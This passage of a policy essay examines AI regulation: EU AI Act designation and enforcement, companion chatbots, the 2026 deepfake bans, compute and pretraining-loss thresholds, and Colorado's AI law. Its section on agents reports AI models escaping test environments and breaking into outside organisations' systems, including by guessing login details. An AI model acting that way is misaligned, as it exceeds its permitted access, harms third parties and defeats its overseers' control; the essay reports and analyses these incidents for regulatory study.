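- the number of registered end-users

The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. If 12,000 European firms built a model trained with little compute into their customer service, the model would fall below the Act's compute threshold, but the Commission could cite its reach and then consider whether its abilities justify designation. The provider could contest a designation and, after six months, request a reassessment.

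Designating models is more flexible than listing high-risk uses, because the Commission can designate a new kind of model without fitting it into one of eight areas. It can also amend the criteria by delegated act. But some of the evidence arrives late. Once 12,000 firms depend on a model, it is expensive to replace, as the second half of Collingridge's dilemma predicts.

Someone also has to notice the model. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must include reasons and facts. The AI Office may then demand information or evaluate the model, but it does not have to designate the model as systemic-risk because of the alert.

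The duties for models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that officials intended to rely on qualified alerts from the scientific panel in the meantime. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so officials could hardly have relied on its alerts for most of that year.

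### The AI Office since August 2026

Until August 2026 the AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how to assess and reduce risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The dialogues continue, but since 2 August the office has been able to demand information and access to models, require safety measures and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

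On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the recipients had to answer questions about the basic duties, and that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A Commission spokesman confirmed in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) that more than 30 companies had received requests, mostly about safety and copyright.

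Reading the answers will take time. Just before enforcement began, the office's evaluation unit had little more than one person for each company questioned, based on the staff size reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The office's hardest cases concern AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about models escaping control. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. As of 6 December the Commission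 had opened none and was still assessing the replies.

### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays a friend, partner or fictional character, and people talk to it for company. The Act's drafters knew about chatbots in 2021 and worried mainly that users might mistake them for people, which is why Article 50 includes a disclosure duty.

Companionship is not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The list does include emotion recognition, but the Act defines this as working from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A companion chatbot that infers loneliness from typed messages falls outside the definition. The maker of the underlying model has separate duties, but the company that designs the character and decides how it treats a teenager mainly has to meet the disclosure rule.

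The best-known allegations of harm come from the United States and concern Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company over her 14-year-old son's suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship and that the service had not responded properly when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Two Texas families sued that December, alleging that the service had exposed a young girl to sexual content and suggested to a 17-year-old that violence against his parents was an understandable response to limits on his screen time.

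Character.AI contested Garcia's claims and argued that the US constitution protected its chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument so early in the case and let most of the claims proceed. The company announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 it and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle several of the cases before any court had ruled on whether a chatbot caused the harm.

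If the allegations are true, the EU's disclosure rule would have done little to help. Character.AI already displayed a reminder that its characters' words were made up, and a teenager can know that a character is software and still become attached to it. The drafters foresaw the technology and had some idea of the use, but they expected deception rather than the dependence described in the lawsuits.

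Negotiators also had a warning ten months before they agreed on the Act. In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company behind Replika, another companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people.

The Act's prohibition on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including their age, can apply even if the provider did not intend to distort anyone's behaviour. It might cover an AI companion that pressed a lonely child to stay online. But an authority would have to show that the design exploited the child, changed the child's behaviour and made serious harm likely, and it would probably be doing so after the harm had occurred. A high-risk classification would have required the provider to look for these dangers before release.

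### Sexual images and the prohibitions of 2026

The Act's original rules for deepfakes (realistic AI-made pictures, videos or recordings of someone) also relied on disclosure. A person who published one generally had to label it as artificial. A label does little to help a woman whose colleagues are sharing a fake nude picture of her, since the picture humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake.

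The Commission did not include a ban on tools that make manipulated sexual images when it proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025. In January 2026, it opened an investigation into the social network X over its AI tool Grok, after such images and possible child sexual abuse material had appeared on X (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The investigation was under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The Council added a ban to its negotiating position on the amendments in March, and Parliament included a similar one, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

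In the final text, the European Parliament and Council give the spread of "nudification" apps, which remove the clothes from people in photographs, as a reason for acting. They do not name Grok, but the timing suggests that the Grok affair mattered too. Parliament approved the amendments in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the new prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026.

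One prohibition covers realistic sexual or intimate pictures, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. It does not cover cartoonish images of adults or edits that change only the background of an existing intimate picture. The other prohibition covers child sexual abuse material. People who use an AI system break these rules only if they use it for the purpose of making such material, not if they produce it by accident.

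For providers, the law goes beyond intended purpose. It bans the sale of a system made to produce this material, as one would expect. It also bans the sale of a general image editor if two conditions hold:

1. Such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, which users can obtain without significant technical changes.
2. The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

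Suppose a company sells an editor for holiday photographs without adding a filter, and users discover that a simple request makes the people in them appear naked. The company cannot defend itself by saying that it advertised the editor for holiday photographs. It could comply by training the editor to refuse such requests, filtering its output and closing the loopholes that users report. The law requires providers to keep up with the best available methods, so a filter that is adequate today may not be in two years.

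This changes the structure of the Act considerably, because foreseeable misuse, which otherwise matters only within the high-risk tier, can here make a product unlawful. But it also gives providers less certainty, since they have to judge what counts as reproducible and whether their safeguards are good enough.

Lawmakers had little excuse for being surprised by the harm from sexual deepfakes, because the capability, its use and the harm were all visible before the Commission published its first proposal. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace found that 96% of the deepfake videos it had counted online were pornographic and made without consent. Lawmakers misjudged the safeguards, relying on labels and on laws against the people who share the pictures, neither of which stopped companies from offering the tools.

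The correction was quick by the standards of EU legislation, taking less than a year from the Grok investigation to a ban in force. It was also lucky, because the legislature was already considering a bill to amend the Act when the scandal broke.

### Agents that choose their own uses

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running code, searching the web and sending messages, with little human direction. Suppose the recruitment agency from the earlier example tells an agent to fill a vacancy. The agent might write an advertisement, rank the applicants and check their credit records. Ranking applicants and rating creditworthiness are high-risk uses. The agent chose both without being asked, so it is unclear whether anyone changed its intended purpose under Article 25.

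There is nevertheless a good case that the Act covers agents. Its definition of an AI system includes systems with varying levels of autonomy. The Commission's reasoning about general chatbots would also place many general office agents in the high-risk tier. The underlying model may also pose systemic risk. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) argues that some agents could meet those criteria because of their autonomy and their role in critical infrastructure.

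The 2026 amendments strengthened this case. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising a system when the same company makes both the system and the model it is built on. One authority can therefore examine an agent and its model together. But a provider must assess a high-risk system before selling it, which is difficult for an agent because the provider cannot list in advance everything it will decide to do.

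Lawyers disagree more sharply about agents that do harm before anyone sells them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies after guessing login details that it treated as part of the test.

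The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Those risks include loss of control, which can happen before a model is sold. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but thinks it lacks resources, expertise and political backing.

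The opposing argument is based on the Act's scope. The Act applies to providers that place models "on the market" and exempts research, testing and development before that point. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that applying it to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". Other lawyers think the exemption means the Act does not cover these incidents.

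The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, conducted outside the laboratory to gather data. A model that escapes into another company's computers is in the real world, but its escape does not fit that definition well. The Commission's reading is easier to defend when the model, or an earlier version of it, is already on sale. For an entirely new model, that reading stretches the scope clause considerably.

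The rules on reporting have similar gaps. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that future incidents may escape the duty. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires a result such as serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that enters a network and leaves without breaking anything may not meet that definition. Companies may also fail to comply when the duty is clear. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an earlier escape, in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared code.

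The safeguards failed in these incidents because the companies had expected their test environments to contain the models. Lawmakers made a related mistake about when harm would occur. Product law puts its main checks just before sale, on the assumption that a product still in development endangers few people outside the company. A recall is also a weak remedy for an agent that has not been sold. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut one model down and moved to another. He suggests that regulators specify precautions, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its maker has fixed the problem.

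Osogami would replace the basis of the tiers and regulate agents by how long they act without supervision. For example, if experience shows that every sequence of up to 50 actions carries very low risk, a regulator could allow 51 and extend the limit as evidence accumulates. Nobody would have to list an agent's uses, and inspectors could check compliance from the agent's logs. But the proposal assumes that developers have already removed every action that is dangerous by itself, and a single correct password guess could let an agent into someone else's system.

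## Training compute as a trigger for regulation

No list of uses suits a general-purpose model, so in 2023 officials in Washington and Brussels chose to identify the most powerful models by their training compute. This meant they did not have to predict what people would do with a model, but they were relying on a technical forecast that the models trained with the most compute would remain the most capable.

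### Why officials chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the standard argument for using training compute as a trigger for regulation. Developers had been getting more capable models from larger training runs, and many of the new abilities, such as automated hacking, were as useful to criminals as to other users. Regulators looking for dangerous models could therefore start with the largest runs.

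Compute also has practical advantages. Two people who count the compute used in the same training run should get roughly the same answer. The developer books its chips in advance, so it can estimate the total before training starts. If it rents the chips, the cloud company has records that an inspector can compare with the developer's figure.

Good evidence linked compute to ability. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that language models' errors in predicting text fall smoothly as model size, training data and compute grow. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of models, still calls compute a useful proxy for ability.

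### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training text. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token, plus about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

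6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text, the total is 3.6 × 10^25, well above the threshold. Meta released two models of about these sizes in 2024 and reported 3.8 × 10^25 for the larger one, so the formula came within about 5% of Meta's figure.

An inspector can reach a similar number from the hardware. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 90 days, perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

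Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so N in the formula counts only those parameters. The developer also has to add the compute used in later stages of training, which used to be small but has grown quickly.

### The thresholds in force

| Threshold | Source | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | Indicates that a model which generates language, images or video is a general-purpose model |
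| One third of the original model's compute | The same guidelines | Indicates that a company which modifies a general-purpose model has become a provider itself |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Creates a presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk |
| 10^26 operations | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Makes a model a "frontier model" |

The one-third rule keeps most companies that adapt someone else's model from becoming providers. If a hiring-software firm starts from a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, it becomes a provider only after using more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it. Ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised set of examples, takes far less. If the firm cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk.

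The EU and California both count more than the compute used in the first training run. The recitals of the AI Act include fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. California includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for good results.

The American figure of 10^26 comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found no known model above the American threshold at the end of 2024, when about 20 models appeared to exceed the EU's threshold. Illinois has since joined California and New York in passing a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

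The EU can change these numbers more easily than California can. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. In California, the technology department will recommend changes to the definition starting in January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats which companies to cover as one of the state's main early choices.

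The Commission has been slow to use its power to change the threshold. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to a new threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the existing threshold in the following months.

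### The same ability for less compute

A compute threshold becomes a less reliable guide to a model's abilities as developers learn to train more efficiently. Measuring how fast efficiency improves is hard, because most benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) become too easy within a few years, and old and new models have rarely been tested on the same ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, on a single scale. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same ability a year later with about a sixth of the compute.

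| When | Compute for an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | Yes |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | Yes |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | No |

The compute needed for the ability would fall below the American thresholds almost at once and below the EU's after about 15 months. By the same calculation, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP when negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023 would take about 5 × 10^22 three years later, which is less than the amount the Commission uses to test whether a model counts as general-purpose.

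That last figure is uncertain because any error in the yearly rate compounds. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the figure would be 3.7 × 10^23, eight times as much. Estimates also depend on which models a researcher includes. Some developers have made up for weak methods with enormous amounts of compute, and including their models makes later progress look faster than it was at the most efficient companies.

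Not every improvement helps every developer equally. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a training run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If many techniques work like this, small developers will catch up more slowly than a flat sixfold rate implies. This would delay the date at which a given ability can be trained with less compute than the threshold by some months or perhaps a few years, but a fixed threshold would still become inaccurate within the lifetime of most statutes.

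Whether lawmakers should raise or lower the threshold is less obvious. If they fear that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the threshold would have to fall as efficiency improves, because that ability is just as dangerous in the hundredth model as in the first. But regulators may then have more models than they can oversee. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028 even if nobody lowered it. If lawmakers mainly want to watch the few leading developers, they need to raise the threshold.

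Article 51 names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for the Commission to amend the compute threshold. Better algorithms make models below the threshold more capable, which is a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware lets more companies afford training runs above it, which is a reason to raise it. Raising it would fit the Act's wording better, because the Act classifies models by comparison with the most advanced ones, but some models would then leave the systemic-risk category without having become safer.

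### Compute spent after training

Training compute also misses what happens when people run a finished model, which developers call inference. A model can often solve a harder problem if it reasons for longer, or if it produces many answers and selects the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for how far this can replace training, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

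effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is at a tenth of the EU's threshold. If a customer lets it use 10,000 times the normal amount of inference, the exponent rises to 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. On some tasks the model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every threshold in the table.

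This would be expensive, and it does not work everywhere. Extra inference helps most where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and many techniques stop benefiting from more compute beyond a certain point. Developers have been raising that limit, however. OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. The expense would also do little to stop someone who needs only one answer, such as a way into a particular company's network.

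Lawmakers cannot easily repair the threshold by adding inference to the total. Whether a model crossed the threshold would then depend on how each customer ran it, so the same model could be regulated for some customers but not others. As a compromise, Ord suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to make good use of long reasoning. He admits that this would be more complicated and give developers less certainty. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the EU Act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code, and found that none of them attaches a duty to inference.

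Developers can also use inference to improve training. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, used a slow search through many possible moves to improve on its first guesses. DeepMind then trained the program to make those better choices without the search, and repeated the cycle. A language-model developer can similarly have a model work on problems for a long time and train its successor on the best solutions. The EU's rules account for this better because they count the compute used to generate training data.

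### Building on an existing model

A developer can save much of the compute needed to train a new model by starting from a finished one. Pistillo and Villalobos examined several ways of doing this and estimated how much each could weaken a compute threshold.

In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model in this or similar ways can save up to 90% of the compute. A model that would take 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch might then take 5 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold, and keep the same abilities. Model expansion, which means adding parameters to a trained model and continuing to train it, saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. A run that would otherwise take 2 × 10^25 FLOP would stay above the EU threshold with a 20% saving but fall well below it with a 76% saving.

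Fine-tuning usually adjusts a model's abilities without greatly extending them. But Pistillo and Villalobos found an improvement of about 2% once fine-tuning reached 14.4% of the original training compute, and they recommend counting fine-tuning compute when it exceeds 15%. Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider at a third of the original compute, so a company that uses 25% might improve a model noticeably without becoming one. The Commission's choice is defensible, because a 2% gain is small and a lower limit would cover many more businesses.

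Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to correct for these savings, for example by counting a distilled model's compute as up to ten times the actual amount. That would close part of the gap, but it would also replace a count with an estimate, and much of the appeal of compute was that nobody had to argue about the number. The estimate would be open to dispute because the savings vary from case to case and the experiments behind the figures were run for other purposes.

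### Claude models below the American threshold

In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, the American threshold, and many with considerably fewer. Some of the models below the threshold had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reported a clarification from Anthropic that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

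In California and New York, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic is probably still covered, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. Kaplan wrote only of "most" models, and a commenter on backslashN's post pointed out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute. But duties triggered by releasing a frontier model would not apply to many of Anthropic's products. Neither law would cover a rival that used equally efficient methods and kept every training run below 10^26.

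The EU's lower threshold has remained more useful, because it covers any general-purpose model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Some Claude models may fall below even 10^25, since Kaplan said "considerably less" without giving a figure, but the Commission can still designate such models because of their abilities. Models above the threshold may not stay there as training becomes more efficient. If one of these models took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a competitor improving at the sixfold rate could match it a year later with 8.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The 10^23 guideline doesn't have this problem for now, because models of this kind are far above it.

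Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. This qualifies one of the original arguments for using compute as a trigger, which was that it is easy to count. Someone with the developer's records can count it easily, but outsiders have had to guess. A regulator therefore needs the power to demand the figures, and journalists and researchers have little evidence for judging whether a company has wrongly stayed outside the rules.

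The disclosure also affected a dispute about federal law. On 30 November David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticised a proposed safety cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that leading models take roughly 10^27 FLOP to train, about 100 times as much, and that so low a limit would burden small developers to the advantage of rich ones. Four days later, Kaplan's figures placed most of Anthropic's new models less than ten times above the proposed cutoff, which makes Sacks's comparison with leading models look much weaker. His concern about small developers still has force, because a 10^25 FLOP run gets cheaper every year.

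According to backslashN, the worst consequence is international. Several proposed agreements to slow AI development rely on governments monitoring large computing clusters, and they fail if a smaller, unmonitored cluster can build something dangerous. The commenter replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need, which is not clear from the disclosure.

### Pretraining loss

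If compute is a poor guide to what comes out of training, a regulator could measure the output. The candidate that has attracted most attention is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, the tester looks at the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = the average of −ln(p)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. If that probability is one quarter, the loss is 1.39. A lower loss is better. Researchers also report loss as "perplexity", which is e^loss, or 2 and 4 in these examples.

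Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on this and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures to start the process. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, and says he does not know what they will be.

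One clear advantage of loss over compute is that it reflects improvements in the efficiency of pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to the results of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. An official who checked only whether each run exceeded 10^26 operations could not have seen the change.

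Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss, summarised in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng). The most serious is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped it first, even though it was less capable, scoring 137 against o3's 149.

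He also argues that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one, and some changes to training would be hard to classify as either cheating or ordinary research.

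Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Losses are also hard to compare across companies, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.67. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. This seems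 fixable, since a tester could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts.

Pachocki had already listed several of these weaknesses, including the failure to count progress outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit because they want development to slow down soon and expect companies could improve a crude standard once they had one. They worry more that developers would keep discovering better methods without using them, so that progress could advance suddenly if anyone lifted or broke the limit.

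Most of these objections apply to using loss as a ceiling on development. They matter less if a legislature uses loss, alongside compute, only to decide which models deserve a closer look. A model that doesn't meet one threshold might then meet the other, although a developer relying mainly on reinforcement learning and inference could avoid both.

### Capability scores, spending and revenue

Instead of proxies, lawmakers could use a score for overall ability, such as Anthropic's internal measure or the public Epoch Capabilities Index. A draft of SB 1047, an earlier California AI safety bill, came close to this by covering any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version dropped this provision, which would have kept the threshold at the same level of ability even as the compute needed to reach it fell.

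A trigger based on benchmark scores requires someone to keep choosing new tests, since benchmarks quickly become outdated. An overall score can also hide a dangerous capability, because a model with mediocre results in most subjects and excellent ones in virology could score below a harmless general assistant. And since only a finished model can be tested, a company planning its next training run would have to guess which duties it will face.

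The final text of SB 1047 set a threshold that combined 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million. Accountants already record cost, and a cost threshold spares university researchers and small firms. But like a compute threshold, it becomes less effective over time. At the sixfold rate, developers could match a $100 million model for about $17 million after a year and under $3 million after two, even if chips did not get any cheaper.

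Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His veto message asked whether regulation should depend on cost and the number of computations, or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces the cost test with a revenue test. Its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

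A revenue test does not become less effective as algorithms improve, and a company with that much income can afford a compliance department. But a developer's revenue is a poor guide to what its models can do. A start-up funded by investors, or a developer that lets anyone download its models for free, could train one of the world's most capable models without having sold anything.

### Compute as a first filter

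Few defenders of compute thresholds consider them fixed or sufficient on their own, though critics often attack that position. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators update the thresholds and add other measures. Ansari thinks training compute no longer tracks ability among the most advanced models, but still considers a threshold a useful way to find models worth examining. It can rule out almost all other models with very little effort. A bank's fraud-detection program, for instance, takes less than a millionth of the EU's threshold to train, so officials don't need to examine it.

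A badly chosen threshold does less harm when the law provides a way to correct for it. In the EU, a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 operations can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below. Officials can therefore correct an error in either direction without new legislation, though this takes time and legal fees. California has no equivalent of designation, so a model below 10^26 operations stays outside the definition until the legislature changes it. This makes the choice of number much more important in California, and Kaplan's disclosure more damaging.

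A compute threshold used as a filter should also err on the side of being too low. If crossing it at first only requires the developer to report its test results, covering a harmless model adds little burden, while a dangerous model that is missed may go unexamined until it has caused harm. This argument weakens as the duties get heavier, and Sacks's complaint is strongest against a low threshold that triggers every duty at once.

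Regulators might also count all the compute a company controls. Kaplan wrote that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though single training runs turned out smaller than outsiders had thought. Companies also use compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and inference, and much of this is not counted in any one model's total. A company's overall compute may therefore be a better sign of whether it will build the next surprising model, and it is harder to reduce with a clever training method.

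## Colorado's high-risk AI law, repealed before it took effect

A compute threshold does not cover ordinary software that decides who gets a loan. Colorado's legislators addressed such software in May 2024, when they passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. They specified the kinds of decisions the law covered and left companies to foresee how their systems might discriminate. Two years later, they replaced the law with one that requires much less foresight.

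### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a high-risk system as one that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making one. Such decisions significantly affect a person's access to education, work, credit, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or the price and terms of these. The approach resembles the EU AI Act's, with similar exemptions for narrow procedural tasks and for detecting patterns in past decisions.

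An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could change the outcome. A credit score that a loan officer consulted would count, even if the officer would usually have decided the same way without it.

The law would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". Algorithmic discrimination meant unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on race, age, disability or another protected trait. The developer's duty was limited to uses it intended or had agreed to by contract, but the deployer's was not.

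The deployer also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact at least once a year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, data and performance, analyse any foreseeable risk of discrimination and list the steps taken against it. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. Anyone who discovered that a system had discriminated had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general, who alone could enforce the law. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports a penalty of $20,000 per violation.

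### Foreseeability as a legal standard

"Reasonable care" comes from negligence law, in which a court compares what someone did with what a careful person in the same position would have done. Colorado's legislators therefore left it to each company to predict how a particular model would go wrong, and the attorney general and the courts could later decide whether the company had tried hard enough.

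Suppose an online lender with 120 employees decides on personal loans using a model it bought from a developer. (The law exempted banks if their own regulators imposed equivalent rules.) The developer warns in its documentation that the model underrates people with limited English, a trait the law protected. Because this risk is known, the law would have required the lender to address it.

The model also uses applicants' postcodes. Nobody has told the lender that this disadvantages Black applicants, but many American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, and a careful lender would know to check. The risk is reasonably foreseeable even if the lender has never thought about it.

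The case is harder if the model reads applicants' bank transactions and gives lower scores to people who stop buying alcohol and start spending more at pharmacies. Many of them are pregnant, and reproductive health was a protected trait under the law. The lender would say that nobody could have predicted this combination. The attorney general might reply that models are known to infer private traits from ordinary data, so a careful lender would have tested for it. Who is right depends on how specifically a company must be able to foresee a risk, which the law did not define.

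This standard had two advantages. It would have kept up with research without new legislation, because once a researcher had published the finding about pregnancy, every lender would have had to take it into account. It would also have given companies less reason to avoid looking for harm, a habit Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking", because a lender that had never tested its model could not have defended itself by saying it knew of no problem.

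But the lender could not be sure in advance what would count as reasonable care, and a judge who already knows the outcome may think it was easy to foresee. The law reduced this uncertainty by presuming that a company had used reasonable care if it carried out the listed duties. It also offered a defence to a company that found and corrected its own violation while following a recognised framework, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's. A nervous lender might have put more effort into documenting its procedures than into looking for unusual risks.

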